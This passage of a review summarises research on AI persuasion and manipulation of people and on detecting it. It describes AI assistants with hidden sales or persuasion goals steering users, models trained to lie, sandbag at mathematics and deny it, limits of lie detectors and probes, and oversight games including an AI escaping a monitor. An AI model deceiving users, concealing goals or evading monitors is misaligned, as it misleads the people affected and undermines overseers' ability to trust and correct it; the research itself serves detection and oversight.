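Every version of the shop promoted the sponsored books in some way, so the experiment can't show how many people would have accused an impartial assistant of bias. The stakes were also low, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse on average than the rest. People therefore had little reason to be on their guard.

Participants could also give up their book for a $1 bonus, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasive conditions, and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search engine. Most people who had kept a book still wanted it, either because it suited them or because they had already convinced themselves that it did.

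### Whether manipulative tactics give the AI away

People might be more likely to notice an AI that uses recognisable tactics, such as guilt or false urgency. Akbulut and colleagues tested how well such tactics work in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly arguing for one side. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

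In the policy conversations, the first version used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Yet the two did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views on the policy, signed a petition or donated money. The first version did better on one of the four measures for investments, and it reversed more people's preferences about supplements. Results for participants in India differed significantly from those for participants in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

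Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while maligning other people and raising doubts about the listener's surroundings were associated with more. People may recognise a guilt trip and resist it, or the model may equally have used guilt when someone was already resisting. These correlations can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, someone who watches for scare tactics and guilt trips may be watching for the tactics least likely to work on them.

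Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured both harmful choices and suspicion. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems about purchases or emotional matters, such as conflicts with others. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three AI assistants and rated the options again. The first assistant tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

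In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second assistant and 59.6% with the third. The paper gives the rate for the helpful assistant as 28.3% in one place and 35.8% in another. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% and 41.5% for the manipulative assistants and 12.8% for the helpful one. The psychological tactics therefore did not measurably increase the number of harmful choices.

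The manipulative tactics did seem to make people more suspicious. The researchers didn't ask participants about hidden motives, but some mentioned them anyway. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% did so after talking to the assistant with only a hidden aim, and 28.9% after talking to the one that also had tactics. Nobody did after talking to the helpful assistant. Each group had about 39 people, so these percentages represent roughly five and eleven people, and the difference between the two manipulative assistants is uncertain. More people might have admitted to suspicions if asked. Still, at least three-quarters of participants described each manipulative assistant as helpful.

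Both experiments suggest that an AI can steer people without conspicuous tactics. An AI with a hidden goal often needed only ordinary-sounding advice, which gave people less to notice.

### Emotional wording and weak arguments

Wording can also hide the weakness of an argument. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 short arguments that contained a logical fallacy, such as attacking the speaker or citing a belief's popularity as proof. They used language models to rewrite the arguments in more emotional terms, aiming to keep the reasoning the same. Native English speakers with some higher education then read 1,000 original and rewritten arguments and named any fallacy they saw in each.

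The share of arguments that people identified as fallacious fell from about 91% to 86%. They had more trouble naming the type of fallacy. Their F1 score on this task, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed fallacies and wrong labels, fell by 14.5% from 0.563. Emotionally loaded words lowered performance most with three of the four models, possibly because they were mixed into the faulty reasoning, whereas an added story left that reasoning intact. Some of the fall may have come from changes to the arguments themselves, since in an earlier check about one rewrite in ten had altered the underlying reasoning.

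However, the rewritten arguments were barely more convincing. Across all the arguments, 59% of ratings were "not convincing at all", and the average was 1.67 out of 5. Readers could often tell that an argument was bad without being able to say what was wrong with it. They were also looking for fallacies, and in simple textbook examples. Because every argument contained a fallacy, the experiment could not measure how often people reject sound arguments by mistake.

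Emotion does not always make people easier to mislead, either. *Emotions in misinformation studies* found that most people who felt angry after reading false news were sceptical of it. In the fallacy experiment, people who felt fear did worse at naming fallacies than those who felt no emotion, but those who felt enjoyment did no worse.

### Whether people who notice also resist

The sponsored labels made people more aware of promotion without clearly changing what they bought. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) similarly found that detailed labels changed how people saw a chatbot that flattered them, but that none of the labels tested made them less susceptible to its advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of tools to protect users from manipulative chatbots, cites earlier research in which people who could identify a manipulative design still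 said it had influenced them.

Warnings about political persuasion have worked much better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a model that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that developers or others can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

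The content of a warning seems to matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that was campaigning for it. Their views moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, and moved only 6.3 points. The simple label probably failed because 98% to 99% of each group, including the unlabelled one, knew they had been talking to an AI. The group that saw the instructions was more aware of a persuasion attempt and reported arguing back more in their heads.

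It isn't clear why warnings halved political persuasion but did little to protect shoppers and people receiving flattering advice. People who know that a chatbot is campaigning for a policy can think of arguments against the policy, but there may be no obvious argument against a pleasant-sounding novel. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and a label doesn't remove that feeling. Alternatively, people who have just read a warning may not want to admit that the chatbot persuaded them, which would affect a survey answer more than the choice of a book. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment included a donation decision with money at stake, but they averaged it with four survey answers.

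Even if the reduction is real, it shows that warned people were harder to persuade, not that they were better at telling good arguments from bad. In both political experiments, everyone talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Neither experiment had a comparison group that talked to a balanced chatbot, so they could not show whether the warning also made people reject sound information. In the deepfake experiments, a general reminder made viewers doubt both genuine and fabricated testimony. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's trust in generative AI as a whole, which is mildly reassuring, though people could keep that general trust and still dismiss a good argument from the chatbot they were talking to.

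There is little evidence that experience or training improves detection itself. The professionals in the older research were no better at spotting lies, and Bond and DePaulo excluded studies that trained the judges. People who know the subject may be somewhat harder to persuade. In the contests, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew relatively more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. A short warning is easy to give and repeat, but its effect may fade as people get used to it. None of these experiments tested people who had practised on many examples of honest and manipulative AI and been told each time whether they were right.

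### The argument that people are not gullible

Some psychologists think people are harder to manipulate than is often feared. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by politicians, advertisers or religious leaders. Humans depend on information from others whose interests differ from their own, so people who believed everything they heard would have fared badly. On this view, evolution has given people a set of mental checks, called open vigilance, that reject doubtful messages but let people change their minds for good reasons.

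The most basic check people make on a message is whether it is plausible. According to *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, the more a message conflicts with what someone already believes, the more likely they are to reject it. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* uses this to explain why people in experiments on advice tend to favour their own prior beliefs. A good argument or trust in the source can overcome their reluctance.

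People can also check a source's motives, which sometimes makes them more discerning. *Beware of vested interests* tested this by asking participants whether conclusions followed logically from statements about a small town. Some arguments came from a respected member of the community and others from a corrupt politician. Participants were better at spotting invalid conclusions when they came from the politician, with no significant difference in how well they judged valid ones. If warnings about AI worked like this, they would help people detect manipulation as well as resist it. However, participants could solve these short logic puzzles using only the information in front of them.

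Several results with AI fit Mercier's account. Readers found most of the fallacious arguments unconvincing, and appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion. Even the AI that beat champion debaters failed to win over about half of the people who initially disagreed with it. Its success also fits the account, because it came from supplying information and arguments, which vigilant listeners are supposed to be open to.

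Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people are less gullible than many believe, but doubts that their vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Evidence about mass persuasion may also be a poor guide to persuasion by chatbots, because a chatbot, unlike an advertisement, can respond to each of a listener's doubts. The same model was more persuasive in conversation than in a single message.

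The main difficulty is that an AI's false claims can pass these checks. An invented statistic about housing costs, for example, makes an argument look better supported and doesn't conflict with anything most listeners know. The plausibility check will catch a false claim only if it sounds wrong. If vigilance works as Mercier describes, plausible falsehoods should persuade about as well as plausible truths, which is roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. People can therefore be quite good at rejecting weak arguments and still fail to notice that an AI is misleading them.

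People also find it harder to check an AI's motives when it conceals them. Most shoppers did not know that the assistant was favouring certain books, so they had no reason to examine its advice more closely. When people later discover that another person lied to them, they have some protection, because they can shun the liar and warn others. Someone who talks once to an anonymous campaign's chatbot may never find out that a claim was false, and would have no one to hold responsible if they did.

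## How well AI models recognise manipulation and lies

People often miss an AI's false claims, but a model could screen their messages in full at little cost. Researchers have tried two approaches: asking a model whether the text of a conversation contains manipulation, and examining the model that wrote the text to estimate whether it believes what it wrote.

### Manipulative conversations

Researchers test text-based detectors on conversations that people have already labelled. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of courtroom dialogue, uses a typical prompt. It tells the model that it is an expert in detecting manipulation, then asks whether any is present, which speaker is mainly responsible, and which techniques from a fixed list that speaker used. Some versions add a few solved examples, but the model gets no information about the case beyond the conversation.

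*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 4,000 dialogues from film scripts that several later studies build on. Three students labelled each dialogue according to whether a speaker was using language to control someone's mental state for the speaker's own benefit. The students agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.596, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so many tests use only the 2,915 dialogues on which all three gave the same answer. On these, GPT-4 Turbo caught 68% of the manipulative dialogues it was tested on and wrongly flagged 35% of the non-manipulative ones (312 of 899). Llama-2-13B wrongly flagged 879 of the 899. The models tended to mistake swearing and general hostility for manipulation.

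Newer datasets use less theatrical material. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses group conversations from reality television. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos and tested several more recent models on film, web and courtroom dialogues. The table gives their results for GPT-5 Chat, with false positive rates calculated from the reported precision and recall.

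| Source of dialogues | Manipulative dialogues flagged | Harmless dialogues flagged | Accuracy | Accuracy if every answer were "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 96% | 80% | 73% | 69% |
| Web videos | 95% | 84% | 71% | 70% |
| Courtrooms | 46% | 5% | 65% | 61% |

On film, web and court dialogues alike, GPT-5 Chat was less than four percentage points more accurate than a detector that labels everything manipulative. It flagged most of the harmless film and web dialogues but missed more than half of the manipulation in court. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged fewer of the harmless film dialogues, but still about 64% of them. The models may be responding to emotional tone, which is common in films and rare in a lawyer's questions.

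Models show little sign of progress since 2024 at recognising manipulation in the film dialogues. GPT-5 Chat caught far more manipulation than GPT-4 Turbo, but its false positive rate was more than twice as high. The prompts and the exact test dialogues differed, so this doesn't prove that the newer model is worse at telling manipulative dialogues from non-manipulative ones.

These false positive rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary conversation. Both research teams searched for dialogues that looked manipulative before anyone labelled them, so many of the harmless ones are borderline cases. But manipulation is also much rarer in ordinary conversation than in these datasets, which tends to raise the share of flags that are wrong. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo over the full collection of film dialogues and checked 1,378 of those it flagged, they judged only 464, about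 a third, to be manipulative.

In all these dialogues, people manipulate other people. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI assistants that companies use to advise customers. They gave each assistant a hidden sales goal and had the customer mention a difficulty, such as anxiety or a lack of money. In one scenario, a customer short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

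Jiang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could recognise replies that exploited the customer's difficulty. Half the replies in each test set did, so random guessing would score 50%. General-purpose models with no training for the task averaged at most 62% accuracy. Smaller models trained on labelled examples reached 79%, but they did worse when the customer had a kind of difficulty missing from the training data.

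### Persuasion techniques and fallacies

Other benchmarks test whether a model can name the technique in a passage, such as loaded language, an appeal to fear or a false choice. They usually report an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false flags. In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet scored about 0.50 out of 1. Small and mid-size models scored between 0.26 and 0.40 in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026). In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a detector trained for just six techniques scored 0.82 at labelling whole sentences, but a preliminary version scored only 0.30 at finding the exact phrase. These scores aren't comparable because the studies used different lists of techniques.

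AI models recognise some manipulation techniques much more easily than others. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree et al., 2025) tested GPT-4 and several small open models on 23 techniques. The models were good at recognising appeals to authority, fear and patriotism, which tend to have characteristic wording. They were very poor at recognising red herrings and attacks on someone's reputation, where several models scored below 0.20. Recognising a red herring requires knowing what would have been relevant. Prompt wording also mattered a great deal. Llama 3 8B's score for whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing the critic of something similar) rose from 0.11 to 0.70 when the prompt described each technique.

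High scores on fallacy benchmarks can also be misleading. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, argue that detectors learn to recognise an argument's form but not whether it is used properly. For example, citing a climatologist about the climate is a sound appeal to expert opinion, while citing a talk-show host is a fallacy with the same form. To test whether detectors can distinguish the two, a benchmark must include sound arguments with the same form as a fallacy. The researchers' annotators found just 3 among 183 "valid" examples from four benchmarks.

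Singh and colleagues therefore used a language model to write the missing examples. For each fallacy, it wrote a sound argument of the same form and another argument on the same topic with a different form. A classifier wrongly flagged 58.9% of the sound arguments that shared a fallacy's form, compared with 16.6% of the valid examples in the original benchmark. The arguments with a different form helped rule out that the classifier was simply reacting to machine-written text. It labelled only 0.4% of them as the original fallacy, and 85.9% as the fallacy matching their own form. Three language models not trained on the benchmark showed the same pattern.

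A detector that flags arguments by their form would work poorly against the most effective AI persuaders. They supply evidence and cite authorities, as honest experts do, so the detector would flag the experts too.

### The effect of model size

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much persuasion improves with each tenfold increase in training computation, but no study has done the same for text-based detection. The available comparisons are small and inconsistent. In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Claude Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, did clearly worse than the other two, but Opus did no better than Sonnet overall. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini spotted arguments for deliberately wrong answers. GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate.

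Training for the task can matter more than a model's size. Gao and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters that reached 73% accuracy on the film dialogues, about the same as GPT-5 Chat. A version six times larger was only three or four percentage points more accurate. *AICompanionBench* (2026) used 20 models to judge the safety of conversations with AI companions, and their false positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%. The model with the lowest rate had only 4 billion parameters, though a detector can achieve a low rate by flagging very little.

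Larger models are not necessarily more resistant to manipulation. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested models on web tasks with dark patterns, designs that trick users into choices they didn't intend. The tricks worked on a 3-billion-parameter model 38.5% of the time and on a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family 73.7% of the time. The larger model was also much better at completing the tasks, so the tricks may have worked more often partly because it was better at following a website's prompts, including the deceptive ones.

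### A narrow detector that works well

Detectors can do much better on a narrower task. Some shopping and search services now use a language model to rank results, which gives sellers a reason to write product descriptions that persuade the model. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for these descriptions. A language model scores each description from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories or step-by-step reasoning that lead the reader to a verdict. Two simpler checks look for garbled text and descriptions stuffed with search terms.

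The overall score is the larger of two numbers. One is a weighted average of the five scores. The other depends only on the highest of them, *m*, and applies when *m* is at least 0.65:

score from the strongest device = 0.5 + 0.6 × (*m* − 0.65)

The system flags any description that scores 0.55 or more. A description whose strongest device scores 0.8 gets 0.59 and is flagged, while one whose strongest device scores 0.7 gets 0.53 and is not. In practice, one forceful device triggers a flag, but several mild ones do not.

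Yu and colleagues tested the detector on 1,152 descriptions that an automated attack had repeatedly rewritten to reach the top of the ranking. It caught 89.6% of those that used step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those that imitated customer reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. These results are far better than those for manipulative dialogue. But if 1% of all descriptions were manipulative, only about 44% of those it flagged would be manipulative.

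Differences in length could have explained this result. The manipulative descriptions had a median of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for the honest ones, and a program that measured only length did almost as well as the persuasion score (an AUROC of 0.988). Yu and colleagues therefore compared manipulative and honest texts of similar length. At both ends of the range where the two groups overlapped, the length-only program fell almost to chance, at 0.55 to 0.58, while the persuasion score stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. They also cut each manipulative description so that it was no longer than an honest one. The length-only program then did no better than chance, while the persuasion score still reached 0.82 to 0.96, depending on how much of the manipulation remained.

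The shortened attacks exposed a weakness, however. They were much less effective, putting the product in the top three 17.5% to 19% of the time, compared with 51% for the full versions. But at its normal threshold the detector hardly reduced that success, because most of the attacks that worked were too mild to trigger it. Tests on other kinds of text showed the same problem:

| Text added to a product description, or way of rewriting it | Share flagged |
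|---|---|
| Claims of expert authority | 100% |
| Fake evidence of popularity | 100% |
| Invented quotations | 70% |
| A gentle blend of several techniques | 26% |
| Invented citations | 13% |
| Made-up statistics | 3% |
| A more confident tone | 2% |
| Honest improvements in style | 1.7% |

The detector barely distinguished made-up statistics from honest editing. Yu and colleagues designed it not to judge whether claims are true, because honest descriptions are full of specifications it could not check.

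Its success also depends on the setting. An honest product description mostly lists facts, so any strong attempt to persuade stands out. On informational web pages, the share of attacks caught fell to 50% for step-by-step reasoning and 77% for imitation reviews. In a political conversation, honest advocates also appeal to authority and criticise the alternatives, so a detector of persuasive devices would presumably flag them too. Email phishing filters are another narrow case, covered in the section on elections and fraud.

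### Predicting who will change their mind

A detector might still be useful if it could identify the conversations that influence people most. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a dataset called PUPPET, in which 1,035 people in the UK and the US asked a chatbot for everyday advice on subjects such as loneliness or investing. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, which could be beneficial or harmful, such as making the user dependent on AI. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

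Shen and colleagues then ran several existing detection prompts on the transcripts. Scores from the *MentalManip* and *CLAIM* prompts had almost no correlation with the size of the change in belief (−0.02 and 0.04). Only a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was had a significant correlation, at 0.14. The detectors may still have identified manipulation correctly, since a person can ignore an obvious guilt trip or change their mind because of good information. But counting tactics is evidently a poor way to estimate a chatbot's influence, as Akbulut and colleagues' experiments had also suggested.

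Asking models to predict the change directly worked better. Four models read each conversation, along with the person's initial rating, and predicted the final one. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Their root-mean-square errors were still large, at 20 to 22 points. Predicting the same average change for everyone would have produced an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. Some models were also biased. GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low on average, and Llama 3.1 70B's were 2.8 points too high. Adding the participants' demographic details and personality scores made little consistent difference.

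All four were older models, and newer ones may predict better. Better prediction would not clearly favour detection, because a persuader can use it too, as the reward model in the 2025 experiments did.

### What the text leaves out

Some detection errors would remain even if models became much better at reading text, because honest and manipulative messages can be identical. Suppose three of ten good studies of a policy found that it works. A chatbot with information on all ten could describe only those three, accurately and in a reasonable tone. An honest advocate who had never seen the other seven might write the same message. A reader would have to find the other studies to see that the message is misleading.

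Fabrication is also hard to detect from the text alone. A made-up figure for a policy's effect looks like a real one until someone looks for the source. In Singh and colleagues' example, the soundness of an argument from authority depends on the cited person's qualifications, which the writer may misstate. Yu and colleagues conclude that their detector needs a second system to check claims against outside information.

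The automatic fact-checker in the 2025 persuasion experiments showed that such checking is feasible for individual claims. Benchmarks that provide only the text therefore probably understate how well a detector could do with access to sources. Omissions are harder to detect because every claim in a selective message may pass a fact-check. The detector would have to search for evidence that the message leaves out and decide whether the omission is misleading.

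A customer who receives bad advice can't see whether the company told its assistant to give it. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to infer this from the conversation, using assistants whose instructions stated their sales goals openly. When the instructions also told the assistant to hide its goal and sound neutral, the detectors' AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance. Training on several styles of instruction raised it to 0.84, so even a concealed goal can leave traces in the text, but using those traces requires collecting examples of similar instructions in advance.

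### How lie detectors work

A lie detector tests only whether a model believes its own statement, so it needs no outside sources, but it does need some access to the model. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four such detectors at the UK AI Security Institute.

The simplest way to detect lies is to have another model, in this case GPT-5.5 Pro, act as a judge. The judge reads the conversation and the reasoning that the speaking model wrote before replying. The researchers remove any instructions to lie so that the judge can't simply read them. The judge rates its confidence that the speaking model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection. Lies are easy to detect when the reasoning gives the right answer and the reply gives a wrong one.

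After a model makes a statement, another detector gives it 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the subject. For each question, the detector records how much more probability the model assigns to "yes" than to "no". It then compares these 50 numbers with the patterns that tend to follow a lie, which it learned from many earlier honest and dishonest replies.

A probe is a simple classifier that works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. To train the probe, researchers give the model many statements, with instructions to be honest for some and deceptive for others. They record the activations at one layer and fit the probe to separate the two groups. When the model later writes a reply, the probe scores the activations across that reply and averages the scores.

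In their own method, Cooney and colleagues ask the model, "did you lie in the last message?", and apply a probe to its activations as it answers yes or no. The training examples include lies that the model then admitted and lies that it then denied, so the probe can learn to recognise a lie whichever answer the model gives.

The researchers set the threshold for each of the last three detectors to flag about 1% of ordinary replies. Such thresholds are easy to get wrong. An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found an error in the code that set the threshold. The corrected figure was 73.2%.

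### Lies by more capable models

Cooney and colleagues tested 31 openly available models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to see how detection changes as models improve. They asked each model trivia questions and kept only those it answered correctly under neutral instructions, as evidence that it knew the answer. They then asked those questions again with instructions that encouraged either honesty or lying. The lying instructions gave reasons ranging from pressure to role-play, and half also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

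All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general index of ability and the detector's accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that accuracy rose with every step up the ranking. Boxo and colleagues had found a similar trend with probes on a smaller set of models. Their probes were no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% accurate on ordinary models with 7 billion or more, and over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason.

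This is the best evidence that detection can improve along with the models it examines. A probe has an advantage over an unaided human because it draws on the model's internal workings. Cooney and colleagues suggest that more capable models may represent their own honesty in a form that is easier to read. The judge's results need a different explanation, since the judge was the same for every model. More capable models may have written clearer reasoning. None of them were instructed to hide a lie from someone reading that reasoning, and a model that hid its lies would be harder to catch.

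The correlations show that detection improves with capability, but not by how much or whether it improves faster than persuasion. They also concern models instructed to lie about trivia, and some of their false replies may not have been lies. A model playing a role might have adopted the false belief for the conversation.

### Models trained to lie

A model that has learned during training to deceive is a more serious concern than one following an instruction to lie. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such test models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One had learned to treat its user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it used feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny this, then replied that it had no information. Others underperformed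 at mathematics or made up academic citations, and denied doing so.

The table compares the detectors' typical results on these models with their results on the trivia lies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, instructed to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
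|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy, particularly for the probe on the reply. That probe still tended to give lies higher scores than honest replies, but the threshold chosen on ordinary text no longer separated them. A developer could recover some of the loss by using the right threshold, but finding it would require examples of the model's real lies.

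The detectors failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues instructed the original, untrained models to behave like the ones with a secret belief about the user's gender. The probe on the reply and the unrelated questions both did badly even then, which suggests that they don't work well on this type of lie. The probe on the "did you lie?" answer still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its failure on the trained models seems to come from the training itself.

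The judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test made lies easier to detect. To be sure that a model was lying, the researchers kept only cases in which its reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. The result provides little evidence of how well the judge would detect lies from a model that writes down nothing incriminating.

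That selection responded to the labelling problem that Smith and colleagues raised. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or be repeating a phrase it associates with the question. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of earlier test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Flawed tests may therefore explain some of the earlier failures of lie detectors. The newer models were more convincing test cases, because many of them also acted on their hidden beliefs in situations that their training hadn't covered.

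Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other checks. They didn't test models trained to evade the detectors, a problem discussed in the section on training and evaluating AI.

### Why access matters

Even a perfect lie detector of this kind would be little help to someone talking to a stranger's chatbot, because that person usually sees only the chatbot's messages. Probes need the model's activations, the method that asks unrelated questions needs its word probabilities, and the judge performs much worse without the model's written reasoning. The person can ask the chatbot whether it is lying, but whoever runs it can instruct it to say no.

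The trained detectors also have to be fitted to each model separately. Cooney and colleagues even retrained them for each model they had taught to lie, instead of reusing those for the original Qwen models. If a campaign used a model that anyone can download, an outsider could examine the public version but not the campaign's instructions or any training it had added. A company that runs its own model has all of this, so lie detectors are much more practical for developers than for the public.

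Lie detectors also cover only manipulation that involves lying. The airline's assistant could steer a customer to the voucher without saying anything it believed to be false. A campaign could also give its chatbot invented statistics that the chatbot believed were genuine. A lie detector would then correctly find no lie, but the user would still be misled.

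## Contests in which the same models deceive and detect

Games with hidden roles are the most direct way to compare deception with detection. In Mafia, also called Werewolf, one or more players secretly belong to a hostile minority. The other players win by working out who they are and voting them out, and the minority wins by misleading the others for long enough. If a language model plays the minority in some games and the majority in others, its results measure both how well it deceives and how well it detects. Because the rules assign the roles, researchers know which players have a reason to mislead.

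### One unit for both skills

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned such results into Elo ratings, giving each model one rating as a detector and another as a deceiver. The formula comes from chess:

detector's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((deceiver's rating − detector's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A detector 100 points behind wins 36% of games, one 200 points behind wins 24%, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

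Any difference between deceivers' and detectors' ratings comes partly from the rules of the game. Adding a second deceiver would make deceivers win more often and raise their ratings without making any model a better liar. The slopes are more informative because they show how many rating points each skill gains when a model's general ability rises by one point.

### Detection gained more in Mafia and debate

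Engels and colleagues tested 14 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT in early 2025. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 and are an imperfect measure, since people may sometimes vote for the answer they like rather than the one that shows more ability.

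In the Mafia games, five villagers faced one mafia member, who eliminated a villager each night. Each day the survivors talked and then voted on whom to expel. Models' ratings as mafia and as villagers both rose roughly linearly with general ability, but villager ratings rose faster, so general improvement helped detection more than deception.

Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite answers before a judge, favoured detection even more. The judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters work against each other. A stronger model argues better for both the wrong answer and the right one. The pattern held on three sets of 20 questions, but neither rating changed much on a fourth set.

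In a coding game, by contrast, the deceivers' rating rose faster than the detectors'. In a fourth game, a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a monitor, the monitor's rating rose and the escaping AI's stayed mostly flat. A third model narrated that game and decided who had won, so the result depends on what that model judged plausible.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee a model that was 400 points more capable. They assumed a chain of contests, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Oversight must succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For example, two steps that each succeed 80% of the time both succeed 64% of the time. For each game, the researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best result.

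The best estimate was 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing, while random players almost never win at Mafia. Both estimates also come from extending the fitted lines well beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart.

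### How a faster-improving detector can keep losing

In Mafia, detection improved faster than deception yet had a low estimated success rate. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a detector's rating in some game rises by 1.2 points for each point of general ability, and a deceiver's rises by 0.8. Both ratings start from zero, and the deceiver is always 400 points ahead in general ability.

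| Detector's general ability | Detector's game rating | Deceiver's general ability | Deceiver's game rating | Games the detector wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 320 | 14% |
| 400 | 480 | 800 | 640 | 28% |
| 800 | 960 | 1,200 | 960 | 50% |
| 1,200 | 1,440 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 72% |

The detector improves faster throughout but loses most games until its general ability reaches 800, nearly three times the distance between the weakest and strongest models that Engels and colleagues tested. That threshold is sensitive to the slopes. If they were 1.1 and 0.9 instead, the detector would lose most games until it reached 1,800.

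The example also assumes that the capability gap stays the same. If the deceiver gained 1.5 points of general ability for every point the detector gained, their game ratings would rise at the same rate, and the detector would keep winning 14% of games. An unaided person would do worse, because their general ability hardly changes. If the detector stayed at zero while the deceiver's lead grew from 400 to 800 points, the detector's share of wins would fall from 14% to 2%. A steep slope for detectors is therefore useful only if the detector is a model that developers keep replacing with better ones.

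### The opposite result in *Among Us*

Other researchers have found that deception improves faster than detection. *Hoodwinked* (2023), an early example, paired more and less advanced models in a text-based murder game. The other players banished the more advanced models in 36% of games and the less advanced ones in 51%. The difference seemed to come from the discussions, because players who had not witnessed a murder were usually less likely to vote against the more advanced model.

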